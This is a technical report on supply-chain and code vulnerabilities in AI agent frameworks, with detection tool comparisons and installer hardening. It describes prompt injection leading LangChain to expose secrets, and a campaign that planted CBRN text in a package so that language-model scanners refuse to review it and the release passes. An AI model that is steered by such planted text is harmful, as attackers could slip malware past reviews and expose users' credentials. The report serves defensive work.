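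LangChain's format for saved data includes an object that stands for a secret. The loader can fill in the secret's value from an environment variable, where many agents keep their keys. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. *LangChain core vulnerability allows prompt injection and data exposure* (Paganini, 2025) links the flaw to prompt injection, in which hostile instructions in the text a model reads change what the model does. If the application saves the model's replies, an attacker might therefore not need direct access to the saved data.

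Standard rules would probably have missed this flaw, judging by how they work. Rules for unsafe deserialization look for loaders already known to be dangerous, such as Python's `pickle`. LangChain's advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs*, places the core of the flaw in the saving functions, though the harm occurred on loading. The faulty code omitted a step rather than making a suspicious call. To detect the omission, an analyser would need a rule that encodes LangChain's private convention about `lc`.

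A maintainer could write such a rule, with user data as the source, `load()` as the sink and the escaping step as the sanitiser. Anyone who thought of writing it would already have been close to finding the flaw by hand, but the rule would still be useful for catching a repeat. Yarden Porat reported the flaw on 4 December 2025. His post for the security company Cyata, *All I Want for Christmas is Your Secrets*, instead traces the work to earlier research on breaking secret managers, the products that companies use to store credentials. LangChain fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5.

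### Langflow's code-execution flaw

Langflow is a tool for building agents and workflows out of components, which can contain Python code. Its users can make a flow public so that visitors can run it without logging in. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, visitors could also submit their own flow to the endpoint that builds public flows, replacing the stored one. The submitted flow could contain any Python code, which Langflow ran with `exec()` and no sandbox.

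The security company Sysdig saw the first attempts to exploit the flaw about 20 hours after Langflow published its advisory, according to VPN Central's *Critical Langflow flaw was exploited within 20 hours*. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 March 2026 and set 8 April as the deadline for dealing with it, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026). Langflow 1.9.0 fixes the flaw.

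In principle, this is an easy case for static analysis, because data from a web request reaching `exec()` is one of the most familiar patterns. A standard rule could well have flagged the call if the analyser had followed the data through the code that assembles a flow. LLMSmith, an early research tool, had found 11 call chains leading to code-execution functions in Langflow 0.2.7, a version from 2023.

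Langflow runs its users' Python on purpose, so a reviewer would have had good reason to dismiss an alarm about `exec()` as intended behaviour. The mistake was letting a visitor supply the code without logging in, and a rule can find that only if it covers who may call which functions. Standard rules are weak on this. In tests on OpenClaw by Zhang and colleagues, Semgrep's standard rules flagged 5 of 10 cases of missing authentication, and those of CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, flagged 3.

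Langflow's developers had already fixed a similar flaw, CVE-2025-3248, by requiring a login at another endpoint that ran submitted code. They could not do the same here because public flows have to work without a login, as the finder explains in HackerNoon's *CVE-2026-33017*. If they had searched for every other route from a web request to `exec()` after the first flaw, they would have had a good chance of finding the second. Static analysis suits that kind of search because the reviewer already knows which alarms deserve attention.

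### What studies of agent software have found

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes LLMSmith, one of the first tools for finding exploitable flaws in agent frameworks by static analysis. LLMSmith started at three kinds of sink (`eval`, `exec` and functions that start another program) and traced calls backwards until it reached a function that applications use directly. It did not track how data moved through the code, so people had to check each result. It found 51 call chains in 11 frameworks in about 20 seconds. Seven of the chains could not run an attacker's code, a false-alarm rate of 13.7%. The team found 20 vulnerabilities in all. The reported miss rate of 25% covers only indirect calls, of which the tool failed to resolve two out of eight.

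LLMSmith did much worse when another group, Liu, Zhang and colleagues, tested it on 20 popular agents. It found 10 real flaws, missed 25 and raised 332 false alarms. Sixteen misses were due to its short list of sinks, which would be easy to extend, and nine to indirect calls, which are much harder to handle. The rise in false alarms may be partly because most of the agents were complete applications with code that users could not influence.

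Their own tool, AgentFuzz, is a fuzzer, which tests a running program with many generated inputs. It uses static analysis to locate the sinks and a language model to write requests that might reach them. It then rewrites the requests based on how close each one came to a sink, and reports a flaw only when a test input reaches the sink. On the same 20 agents, it found 34 flaws with no false alarms. It used about three and a half hours of processor time per agent, and someone had to set up each agent by hand.

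AgentFuzz missed only one of the 35 known flaws, but the known flaws were only those that the two tools had found. The researchers reviewed 83 of the nearly 800 sinks that AgentFuzz had cleared and found one more real flaw. At that rate, the cleared sinks would contain about ten flaws, although a single case is a weak basis for an estimate.

TaintP2X compared three tools on 35 known flaws in software that uses language models. Its own tool found 27, LLMSmith found 17 and AgentFuzz found 7. AgentFuzz could not analyse 23 of the flaws, mostly because they were in libraries such as LangChain and not in complete agents that it could run. This seriously limits its use for checking frameworks, as opposed to applications built with them.

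He and colleagues also ran TaintP2X on 4,772 open-source projects. Tracing alone produced 263 suspicious paths, of which 168 were false alarms. After the language model DeepSeek-V3 reviewed the sources and sanitisers, 114 paths remained, of which 36 were false alarms. The number of real flaws found also fell, from 95 to 78. The researchers report losing only four real flaws in the review, which does not match the drop of 17, so it is unclear how many real flaws the filtering removes.

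#### Standard rules and rules written for agents

Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence on standard rules. They collected 446 advisories for OpenClaw, wrote rules based on the 229 published before April 2026, and tested them on the 217 published later. Semgrep's standard rules flagged 21.7% of the later flaws and CodeQL's flagged 13.8%. Together they flagged only 31.3%. With the new rules added, Semgrep flagged 66.8% and CodeQL 75.1%.

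These figures rest on a lenient count, in which any alarm in a file that the developers changed for the fix counted as a detection, even if the alarm concerned something else. They also come from a single agent, written in JavaScript and TypeScript, whereas most frameworks in this report are in Python.

The new rules worked best on flaws that follow a recognisable code pattern. Semgrep's standard rules detected none of 15 flaws involving symbolic links (files that redirect to other files), and the extended set detected 13. CodeQL's detection rate for incomplete lists of forbidden inputs rose only from 12.5% to 50%. Code with an incomplete list looks like code with a complete one, so an analyser can't tell them apart unless someone specifies what the list should contain. The LangChain flaw was difficult to detect for much the same reason.

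The extended rules produced many false alarms when the researchers ran them on the current version of OpenClaw, which has more than 16,000 files. Each analyser raised about 3,500 alarms or slightly more, and only three of the 25 sampled from each (12%) were correct. An alarm counted as correct if the code matched the pattern in the rule, whether or not anyone could exploit it. All six correct alarms came from narrow rules, such as one for error messages that include internal details. The broad rules that raised the most alarms produced no correct ones in the sample. A team could reasonably let the narrow rules block a release and keep the broad ones for occasional audits.

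Analysers do much better on small programs. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared CodeQL with human review on 40 short programs written by models, and the two disagreed on only three. But on OpenClaw, 21 of CodeQL's 104 standard queries, including the one for command injection, each failed to finish within four hours. A vendor's accuracy figures from small test programs are therefore weak evidence of how well its analyser will work on a large agent.

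*VIPER-MCP* tests tool servers both statically and dynamically. It traces tainted data to find suspicious tools, then has a language model write requests to an agent until one triggers the flaw or the attempts run out. Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 open-source repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws. They do not count a tool as flawed if its stated purpose is to run commands. Langflow would have needed the same distinction.

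| Tool | Measured by | Tested on | False alarms | Missed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | Liu, Deng and colleagues | 11 frameworks | 13.7% | 25% (indirect calls only) |
| LLMSmith | Liu, Zhang and colleagues | 20 agents | 97% | 71% |
| AgentFuzz | Liu, Zhang and colleagues | 20 agents | 0% | 3% |
| TaintP2X | He and colleagues | 4,772 projects; 35 known flaws | 32% | 23% |
| Semgrep, standard rules | Zhang and colleagues | 217 OpenClaw flaws | – | 78% |
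| CodeQL, standard rules | Zhang and colleagues | 217 OpenClaw flaws | – | 86% |
| Semgrep, with agent rules | Zhang and colleagues | Current OpenClaw; 217 flaws | 88% | 33% |
| CodeQL, with agent rules | Zhang and colleagues | Current OpenClaw; 217 flaws | 88% | 25% |
| VIPER-MCP | Sun and colleagues | Tool servers | 0% | 7.7% |
| Two earlier tools | Sun and colleagues | Tool servers | 24.6–43.1% | 63.8–73.1% |

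Where the table gives two test sets, the false-alarm rate comes from the first and the rate of missed flaws from the second. The rows do not rank the tools, because the studies used different software and counted flaws differently. Each new tool also outperformed its predecessors in a test that its own developers designed. LLMSmith's false-alarm rate rose from 13.7% to 97%, which is a good reason to try any such tool on one's own code before relying on its published figures.

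#### Analysis by language models

Language models can also do the analysis by reading the code and testing suspected flaws. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) argues that this should work because models already have some knowledge of how common libraries behave, so nobody has to describe each one in a rule, and because they can run a test, look at the result and try again.

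*Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) used agents in this way to look for new flaws similar to known ones. They found 40 bugs, three of them duplicates, in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and earned $35,000 in rewards. Several of the bugs were complex logic errors that static analysis and ordinary fuzzing struggle to find. The method looks promising for agent frameworks, even though V8 is not agent software, because the LangChain and Langflow flaws were also logic errors. It needs a known bug to start from, and the paper lists cost as an open problem. The AgentFuzz tests used GPT-4o, and language models have improved a great deal since then, so those results probably understate what such tools can do now.

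Some flaws are easiest to find in a running agent. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* found 36 flaws in 16 of 20 popular agents that let an attacker exhaust the agent's resources with specially designed requests. Zhang and colleagues left most such flaws out of their static study because they become visible only at run time.

### Reachability analysis

A scanner that compares installed versions with advisories reports every vulnerable release, even if the application never uses the flawed code. Reachability analysis narrows the list by checking whether the application can call the flawed function. It builds a call graph from the application's entry points through its dependencies and searches for a path to that function. A stricter form adds taint analysis to check whether an outsider can control the data passed to the function.

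In the LangChain case, the analysis would look for a code path where the application saves untrusted data and later loads it. The search has to cover the framework as well as the team's own code, because an application that never calls `dumps()` directly may use a framework feature that does.

The method can save considerable work. Of the 83 cleared sinks that Liu, Zhang and colleagues reviewed, users could not control the data in 78, and strict checks protected another four. These sinks were dangerous calls in the agents' own code, so the proportion may differ for known flaws in dependencies. A team with hundreds of open advisories can still use the method to decide which ones to patch first.

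The main weakness of reachability analysis is that it can wrongly report a flaw as "not reachable", and this can happen in several ways with agents. If the model picks a tool by name at run time, the call graph may lack the path to the flawed function. The analysis can also fail entirely on very large frameworks. When Liu, Deng and colleagues tried PyCG, a tool that builds call graphs of Python programs, it produced nothing for LangChain or LlamaIndex in more than 24 hours. A product that treats a timeout as "no path found" would report every flaw in such a framework as unreachable.

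The analysis must also treat every endpoint of a deployed service as an entry point. Langflow runs as a server, so an attacker's web request can reach the flawed function even if the company using Langflow has no code that calls it. An analysis that starts only from the company's code would then wrongly clear Langflow. Even a correct result can become wrong when a developer later adds a tool or turns on a feature.

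A "not reachable" result is therefore a good argument for delaying the patch to a vulnerable release but a poor one for skipping it. Teams can share the result with customers in a VEX statement, a format that a later section covers.

Reachability analysis does not help with a malicious release that runs harmful code at installation or start-up. The start-up files in `agent-framework` and LiteLLM 1.82.8 needed no call from the application, so a call graph could have shown no path to the harmful code while that code was sending out the machine's keys. When an advisory describes a release as malicious, the team should skip the reachability check and find out which machines installed the release.

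## Screening new package releases for malicious code

Malicious code can run as soon as someone installs a release, so a team has to examine the release before installing it. Screening uses much the same static analysis as the search for accidental flaws, but it looks for intentionally harmful code. Such code is hard to define because legitimate and malicious packages call the same functions. A build script and a credential stealer may both read environment variables, run a command and open a network connection.

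### Reading a release without running it

A Python release comes as a wheel (a zip archive of files ready to copy into place), a source archive that the installer must build first, or both. A scanner downloads the archive, unpacks it in an isolated folder and reads the contents as text. Even when only downloading a source archive, pip may run its build code to work out its dependencies, so it is safer to fetch the file directly from the registry.

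The easiest check is to look up the exact version in a list of known malicious releases. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes one that covers several registries. This check doesn't help in the first minutes of an attack, before anybody has reported the release.

The scanner then looks for code that runs without being called, such as npm's installation scripts, Python's `setup.py` and the `.pth` start-up files described earlier. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,420 malicious npm releases and found that 72% abused installation scripts. An earlier study it cites found that only 2.2% of npm packages declare such scripts. In 21% of the malicious releases, the whole attack was in the installation script, with no malicious code in any JavaScript file, so a scanner that reads only program code would miss it.

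Malicious Python code appears in a wider range of files. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) reports 92 malicious PyPI releases detected in spring 2025. The malicious code was in `setup.py` in 35 of them, in `__init__.py` (which runs when a program imports the package) in 19, and in other files in 38.

A network call, credential access or obfuscated code is weak evidence of malicious code on its own, but a combination of them is much stronger evidence. In tests by Guo and colleagues, one detector's success rate rose from 3% to 79% when a package both collected data and sent it out. This combination is less informative in agent libraries, because a legitimate library also reads an API key from the environment and sends it to the model provider with every request. A scanner therefore has to check where the data goes as well as what it is.

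### Comparing a release with the previous one

Most of the code in a new release is unchanged from the last one, so a reviewer can concentrate on the changes. This is especially useful for finding tampered releases of established packages. Malware collections consist largely of small packages written for the attack. In the collection used in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026), the median malicious package has 36 lines of code. A tampered LiteLLM release is a large, legitimate program with a small harmful addition, so a detector's score on such a collection is weak evidence of how well it would detect one.

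The team should compare each new release with the last one it trusts, which may not be the most recent. According to Read, the attacker used `agent-framework` 1.26.2 to restore a file that 1.26.1 had altered. In a comparison with 1.26.1, that change would look like a clean-up.

### Comparing a release with its source repository

A malicious release published with a stolen token will usually differ from the source repository. To find the difference, a scanner reads the repository's address from the package's metadata, finds the commit (a saved state of the source) that matches the release's version, usually through a tag, and compares the files. A file in the release but not in the repository is called a phantom file. *SoK* (2025) describes a study of about 14,000 Python packages in which phantom files were a useful sign that a package and a repository did not belong together.

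A stricter test is to rebuild the package from source and compare the result with the published file. Dietrich and White (2026) tried this on popular PyPI releases in *No Snake Oil*. They collected 12,180 releases, excluded those with compiled parts, and ran Oracle's Macaron and Google's OSS Rebuild on the remaining 10,449. Macaron rebuilt 68% of them and OSS Rebuild 57%. The failures included agent libraries. For example, OSS Rebuild could not rebuild LiteLLM 1.83.13 because it did not support that release's build tool.

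Only 15% of Macaron's successful rebuilds and 19% of OSS Rebuild's matched the published wheel byte for byte. Most of the differences were in metadata, such as the recorded version of the build tool. When the researchers compared only the Python source and ignored comments and formatting, the match rates rose to 84% and 94%. A scanner that required identical files would therefore flag most legitimate releases, but comparing source code is practical. The comparison should cover every file, because checking only `.py` files would miss malicious code in a `.pth` file.

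Harmless mismatches between a release and its source still occur. For version 1.5.2 of the testing library freezegun, Macaron built 1.5.1 because it chose the commit that had started the release process, just before the one that updated the version number. Many packages can't be compared because they don't link to a valid repository. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) found in *Reproducibility is Not Enough* that this was true of between 15% and 42% of packages, depending on the registry. Comparison also misses harmful code that an insider adds to the repository itself, as at SushiSwap, because the release and the source will match.

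### What a scanner would have seen in agent-framework 1.26.1

| Signal | In version 1.26.1 | In honest releases |
|---|---|---|
| No matching tag | No `python-1.26.1` tag in the repository | Common; OSS Rebuild found no commit for about 9% of popular releases |
| Wheel without a source archive | Yes, although the project normally publishes both | Fairly common |
| Dependency on an older core | Required core 1.26.0, although the two normally share a version number | Possible after a fix to the packaging alone |
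| New start-up file | `agent_framework_meta.pth` | Unusual, but the build tool setuptools installs one |
| Credentials read and sent out | Yes | Common in agent and cloud libraries |
| Other processes' environment variables read | Yes | Rare outside monitoring tools |
| Obfuscated code | Probably not; the attacker relied on names that suggested telemetry | Common in compressed JavaScript |

The top three signals are easy to check and would have flagged the release before anyone read its code. They were suspicious here because they broke with the project's own habits, but they would be normal in a project that has never used tags or source archives. A scanner therefore needs a record of how each project usually publishes, including its naming scheme, since a search for a tag called `1.26.1` or `v1.26.1` would probably fail for the legitimate releases too.

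The start-up file is the strongest single signal, because a meta-package has no obvious reason to run code whenever Python starts. A rule that holds back any release with a new `.pth` file, whatever its name, would have stopped both malicious versions. It would also have stopped LiteLLM 1.82.8, but not 1.82.7, where the harmful code was in an existing file.

### GuardDog

GuardDog, an open-source scanner from the security company Datadog, automates many of these checks. It applies Semgrep rules to the code and other rules to the metadata. Some of the rules use taint analysis to follow sensitive data to a network call, and a list of known legitimate installation scripts reduces false alarms.

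Guo and colleagues ran 11 detection tools on their malicious releases and on 7,288 popular npm packages that they assumed were benign. GuardDog detected 90% of the malicious releases and wrongly flagged about 2.5% of the benign packages, taking 2.55 seconds per package. Two of its 22 rules, for installation scripts and suspicious web addresses, produced over 90% of the detections. GuardDog detected only 7% of the packages that assembled and ran code dynamically, because its rules were not designed for them.

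Montaruli and colleagues found a much lower detection rate on Python packages, where GuardDog caught only 6.6% of the malicious ones with false alarms limited to 1%. That limit probably explains part of the gap, because it is stricter than GuardDog's normal behaviour and hard to meet with a tool that reports rule matches instead of a finely graded score. The npm test may also overstate GuardDog's performance, because the experts who labelled the malicious releases used it and one other tool to find the lines to inspect. A team that builds agents in Python should test GuardDog on its own dependencies before relying on the npm figures.

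### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read unfamiliar code and judge whether it fits the package's stated purpose. Its results depend heavily on what it receives along with the code. Guo and colleagues compared two reviewers that both used GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI, which they rebuilt from its published description, asks the model to judge the code and then challenge its own conclusions. It caught 44% of the malicious releases. IntelGuard, which first retrieves similar cases from a collection based on more than 8,000 threat reports, caught 94%. Some of those reports may describe the same attacks as the test set, which would inflate IntelGuard's result compared with its performance on new malware.

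Ryan and colleagues tested 13 models with five styles of prompt. Few combinations missed many malicious packages, but in 51% of combinations more than half the alerts were false. The style of prompt mattered far more than the setting that controls randomness. The average F1 score (a combined measure of missed packages and false alarms, with 1 as the best) ranged from 0.23 to 0.74 between styles. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.99, but the detection test used only 10 malicious and 93 benign files, all short. The models were also poor at naming the harmful behaviours in a package, and the researchers recommend them only for selecting packages for human review.

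Models may also recognise famous malware from their training data. *MalTotal* (2026) checked for this with 260 malicious packages published after the models it used were released, and reported that performance stayed strong. Most of the models in these studies are well behind current ones, so the scores probably underestimate what a reviewer can achieve today.

### Why most alerts are false

Malicious releases are so rare that even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alerts. Take some invented numbers: a registry receives 10,000 releases a day, 10 of them malicious, and a scanner catches 95% of the malicious releases and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It raises 9.5 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so roughly 9% of its alerts are right. In general:

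```
share of alerts that are right = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

p = share of releases that are malicious
d = share of malicious releases that the scanner catches
f = share of honest releases that it wrongly flags
```

With these numbers, detecting every malicious release would barely change the share of alerts that are correct, but halving the false alarms would raise it to about 16%.

Montaruli and colleagues measured the real values. They collected 91,949 PyPI releases over 37 days in 2025, of which 216 were malicious, or about one in 426. That is more than twice the invented rate. Their detector, a machine-learning model, performed as follows at different limits on false alarms:

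| Limit on false alarms | Malicious releases caught | False alerts | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 (91%) | 9,152 | 2% |
| 1% | 180 (83%) | 781 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 92 (43%) | 81 | 53% |

The detection rates are probably somewhat too high. The researchers counted a release as malicious only if it was in a public database or one of their own detectors had flagged it, so malware that everyone missed is left out of the count. One of the researchers also works for Endor Labs, which sells package scanning.

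A registry and a company should choose different settings, because a company that checks only the packages it uses can use a much looser setting than a registry that checks everything. The same researchers monitored the 584 Python dependencies of a large software company, which together had 1,596 new releases in those 37 days. Even the loosest setting in the table produced only 46 false alerts, little more than one a day. None of the dependencies was attacked during the test, so it did not measure how many attacks the detector would have caught there.

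The same arithmetic applies to benchmark scores. In the npm test, 97% of GuardDog's alerts were correct, but nearly half of the packages were malicious. The last column below combines the detection and false-alarm rates from Guo and colleagues with the share of malicious releases that Montaruli and colleagues measured. It is only a rough guide because it mixes data from two registries.

| Tool | Malicious releases caught | False alarms | Alerts right at PyPI's measured rate |
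|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, without running the package | 99% | 86% | 0.3% |
| GuardDog | 90% | 2.5% | 8% |
| SocketAI (rebuilt) | 44% | 0.7% | 13% |
| IntelGuard | 94% | 1.5% | 13% |
| GuardDog or IntelGuard | 97% | 3.5% | 6% |
| GuardDog and IntelGuard both | 86% | 0.4% | 34% |

Requiring two tools to agree means missing some malicious releases, but it eliminates most false alerts. It also takes little compute, since GuardDog can screen every release and the slower language model only has to analyze the ones GuardDog flags.

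Some detectors do better in live use. *MalGuard* (2025) scanned 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over about five weeks and flagged 144, of which 113 were malicious. The false alerts were 25 test demonstrations and six pranks. The study did not count the malicious packages that MalGuard missed, so the share it catches is unknown. By contrast, *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) puts the false-alarm rate of current PyPI tools at 15 to 30% and warns that teams respond by switching them off.

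### Quarantine at the registry

PyPI started a malware-scanning pilot in 2020 and ended it two years later because it raised too many false alarms, according to Montaruli and colleagues. PyPI's maintainers had about 20 minutes a week for such alerts. PyPI now depends largely on outside researchers who run their own scanners and report what they find. In 2025 it received more than 2,000 malware reports and closed 66% of them within four hours, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook.

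Administrators are cautious about acting on a report because deleting a project is practically irreversible. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) introduced a milder option. A quarantined project disappears from the index that installers read, and its owner cannot change it, but an administrator can restore it. In the first months, PyPI quarantined about 140 projects and cleared only one, whose owner had removed obfuscated code that broke the rules. The post also proposed quarantining a project automatically after two trusted researchers, or one trusted researcher and one ordinary user, had reported it.

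PyPI quarantines whole projects because, when it designed the feature, it regarded malicious releases of established packages as rare, so the LiteLLM quarantine blocked good releases too. PyPI now publishes each project's status in its index, which lets installers and mirrors automatically warn users about a quarantined package or refuse it.

A release can also change after a team has screened it. PyPI lets maintainers add files to an existing release, such as a wheel for another operating system, and an attacker with a stolen token could do the same. Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files once a release is 14 days old (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). PyPI knew of no attack that had used this method. For younger releases, a team should record the hash of every file it has screened and allow only those files.

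### How attackers evade scanners

Guo and colleagues found no evasion technique in 80% of the malicious releases they studied, which they attribute to npm's lack of scanning before publication. Simple disguises can work well, however. Montaruli and colleagues automatically rewrote malicious packages without changing what they did, for example by encoding web addresses or calling functions in unusual ways. This cut their best detector's success rate from 95% to 24%. After they trained it on rewritten examples, it caught 87%. But heavy disguise can make packages easier to detect. In the npm test, packages that combined four or more techniques were caught by more tools than the rest.

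#### Code that arrives later

A release may contain only a short program that downloads the harmful part after installation. A scanner cannot inspect code that is not in the archive, and the attacker can serve something harmless until the scans are over. Defenders can hold any release that contains download-and-run code, regardless of what it fetches. They can also run the release in a sandbox. OpenSSF's package-analysis tool installs, imports and executes a package inside nested containers and records the network connections, files and commands, according to *Pack-A-Mal* (2025). A single clean run is weak evidence of safety, since the download can change the next day and some malware checks whether it is in a sandbox.

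#### Code that unlocks beside other packages

A campaign on PyPI that began in September 2026 splits its attack between two packages from different accounts. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) describes the latest pair, mailreader and confext. Mailreader is a working mail parser with harmful data disguised as a configuration file, and confext contains the code that loads such files. The harmful part stays encrypted unless the program has already loaded the popular web library requests, because the key comes from the name of one of that library's modules. A scanner that tests either package alone detects nothing wrong.

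Many agent projects could meet this condition, because requests is widely used and OpenAI's Agents SDK lists it as a direct dependency. Defenders can scan a project's full set of packages together and run new releases in a copy of the real environment, with the usual libraries loaded first. Static rules can also flag code that loads Python objects from a file supplied by another package, which is suspicious whether or not the code has been unlocked.

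#### Text that makes a language model refuse

In June 2026 attackers tampered with pyphetools, a Python package, as part of a wider campaign. OSV's advisory for that release, *MAL-2026-5324* (2026), reports that the JavaScript file in a related package, gpsea, contained text about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. The text has no function in the program and is meant to trigger the safety rules of a language model that reads the file, so that the model refuses to analyse it and the scanner skips it.

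Text planted in a package to make the model refuse to review it works only if the scanner treats a refusal as a pass. A safer scanner counts a refusal, a timeout or an unreadable answer as a failed check and holds the release for a person to review. Legitimate packages seldom contain such text, so a refusal is a useful warning. The scanner can also remove comments and unused text before the model reads the code. It should apply ordinary rules to the same file as well, since the planted text does not affect checks such as a Semgrep rule for start-up files.

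## Setting rules for which releases may be installed

A scanner protects a team only if the installer can't fetch a release before the scan is over. Installers have settings for this, and a company can also place its own server between them and the public registry. The rules limit which files an installer accepts, how new a release may be and who may have published it, so they don't have to recognise malicious code.

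### Exact versions with hashes

Most teams start with a lock file. By default, pip does not check downloads for tampering, according to pip's *Secure installs*. Two commands change that:

```
pip-compile --generate-hashes --output-file=requirements.txt requirements.in
pip install --require-hashes --only-binary :all: -r requirements.txt
```

`pip-compile`, from the separate pip-tools project, writes the lock file (here `requirements.txt`) from the team's own list of packages. `pip install` then stops if any package has no hash. The `--only-binary` option also excludes source archives, whose build code would run during installation.

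The lock file has to cover every package in the dependency tree. Pinning `agent-framework` to 1.26.0 also pins the core package, but the core package accepts any msgspec version from 0.20.0 up to 0.23, so a malicious msgspec release in that range could still be installed. Pinning every version without hashes leaves a smaller risk, because it relies on the registry not to change a package under the same version number, as pip's *Repeatable installs* points out. PyPI also lets maintainers add files to a recent release.

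uv keeps its lock in `uv.lock`. According to Astral, the company that develops uv, the everyday commands `uv sync` and `uv add` can modify this file. A build runner should therefore use `uv sync --locked`, which stops if the lock file no longer matches the project. The equivalents are `npm ci` and `pnpm install --frozen-lockfile`.

The drawback of a lock file is that dependencies don't update until somebody refreshes it, which is also when a malicious release can enter it. Since version 11.1.3, pnpm has checked lock file entries against the team's rules on age and provenance before downloading anything. This blocks an entry that breaks these rules because a colleague created it on a machine with looser settings. Pinning is already fairly common. PyPI estimates that at least half of LiteLLM installs specified a fixed version.

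### An internal registry proxy

A registry proxy is a server that fetches packages from the public registry, keeps copies and passes them on to the company's installers. It lets a security team apply one set of rules to every laptop and build runner, whichever installer they use. For example, Cloudsmith's *Enforce vetting for npm packages with publish date policies* gives a rule that quarantines npm packages published in the last 14 days. Jamison reports that CISA's July guidance recommends a formal review before an agency adopts an open-source tool, and the proxy is also a natural place to enforce that review.

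To use a proxy, a team sets `index-url` in pip, an index marked `default = true` in uv, or `registry` in npm. Teams using pip should avoid `extra-index-url`, which adds the company's registry alongside PyPI and lets pip install the highest version from either. An outsider could then get their own package installed by publishing it on PyPI under an internal package's name with a higher version number. For the same reason, npm's documentation advises companies to own their private scope (the prefix before their package names) on the public registry.

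Lock files can cause an installer to bypass the proxy because they may contain full download addresses. By default, npm replaces the public registry's host in these addresses with the configured registry's, but it leaves other hosts unchanged unless the team sets `replace-registry-host` to `always`. Dependencies that point to a Git repository or a web address also bypass the proxy. npm 12 blocks both unless the team allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026).

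A proxy costs money and takes staff time, and when it fails, nobody can install packages. A developer can also switch back to the public registry with one option, so the rules are only dependable if the firewall blocks direct access to it. After an attack, administrators have to clear the proxy's stored copies, because it can keep serving a malicious release after PyPI has withdrawn the original. The proxy's download logs are useful evidence at that point, as a later section explains.

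### A minimum release age

Malicious releases of well-known packages rarely stay available for long, so an installer that ignores very new releases will miss most of them. This rule is often called a cooldown. The following settings impose a wait of seven days:

| Installer | Setting | Available since | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| pip | `uploaded-prior-to = P7D` | 26.1 | Off |
| uv | `exclude-newer = "7 days"` | 0.9.17 | Off |
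| npm | `min-release-age=7` | 11.10.0 | Off |
| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge: 10080` | 10.16 | One day since pnpm 11 |

The minimum release age is in days in npm but in minutes in pnpm, so a value of 7 copied from npm to pnpm means seven minutes instead of seven days.

A seven-day wait would have kept out both the malicious LiteLLM releases, which were available for about two and a half hours, and the malicious `agent-framework` releases, which were available for less than one hour. pnpm's one-day default is more than nine times as long as the LiteLLM exposure. On 17 November, an installer with a seven-day wait would also have skipped the legitimate `agent-framework` 1.26.0, because it was only five days old. With about one release a week, users who wait seven days will usually be a version behind.

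Wider evidence also supports waiting before installing new releases. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that William Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had exposures of under a week. But a short wait does not stop a patient attacker. The xz back door was in published releases for about five weeks before anyone noticed it.

#### Security fixes arrive late

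The waiting rule delays every release, including security fixes. Attackers began exploiting Langflow about 20 hours after its advisory appeared. If a fix comes out on the same day as the advisory, a strict seven-day wait would leave users exposed for about six days after similar attacks begin.

Installers let teams exempt specific packages from the waiting period. When the wait prevents `npm audit fix` from installing a fix, npm keeps the vulnerable version, warns the user and reports a failure. The team can then add the package to `min-release-age-exclude`, which exempts that package but not its dependencies. uv has a similar setting, `exclude-newer-package`. CodeNote's *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates* describes a team that needed an urgent patch and considered setting the wait to zero. The team exempted the package by name instead, partly because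 somebody might have forgotten to restore the setting.

GitHub's Dependabot is a bot that proposes new versions to developers. Since July, it has by default waited three days after a release before proposing it, but it proposes security fixes immediately, according to *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (Trent, 2026).

An exception should be based on an advisory that names the fixed version, not just on a higher version number. Someone who heard that `agent-framework` 1.26.1 was malicious could easily have mistaken 1.26.2 for the fix.

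#### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

InfoQ's *pnpm 11 rc release* (2026) reports that when pnpm made its one-day wait the default, commenters on the forum Hacker News debated whether a grace period would help detection. If nobody installs a new release, any malware in it may surface a week later instead.

The usual reply is that scanners can detect malicious releases without waiting for a victim. Endor Labs' scanners flagged each malicious Microsoft release within three minutes. npm also scans some packages before publication. Maintainers can now submit a release for approval before it goes live, and can approve it only after a malware scan finishes, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

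The LiteLLM case gives the objection some support, because FutureSearch traced the malware after a computer crashed. With fewer early users, the discovery might have taken longer, but it could have taken more than 60 times as long and still come within seven days. Many users will also keep installing new releases immediately, because the rule is off by default in pip, uv and npm.

#### What goes wrong in practice

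Three days after the LiteLLM attack, Apache Airflow, a widely used program for scheduling data jobs, set uv to ignore releases less than four days old. The change, *Add 4-day cooldown for uv dependency resolution* (Potiuk, 2026), also had to lower the required version of one package because the newer version was too recent. Such conflicts can be hard to diagnose because, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to Protect Against Python Supply Chain Attacks with uv*, uv's error messages do not show that it skipped a release because of its age.

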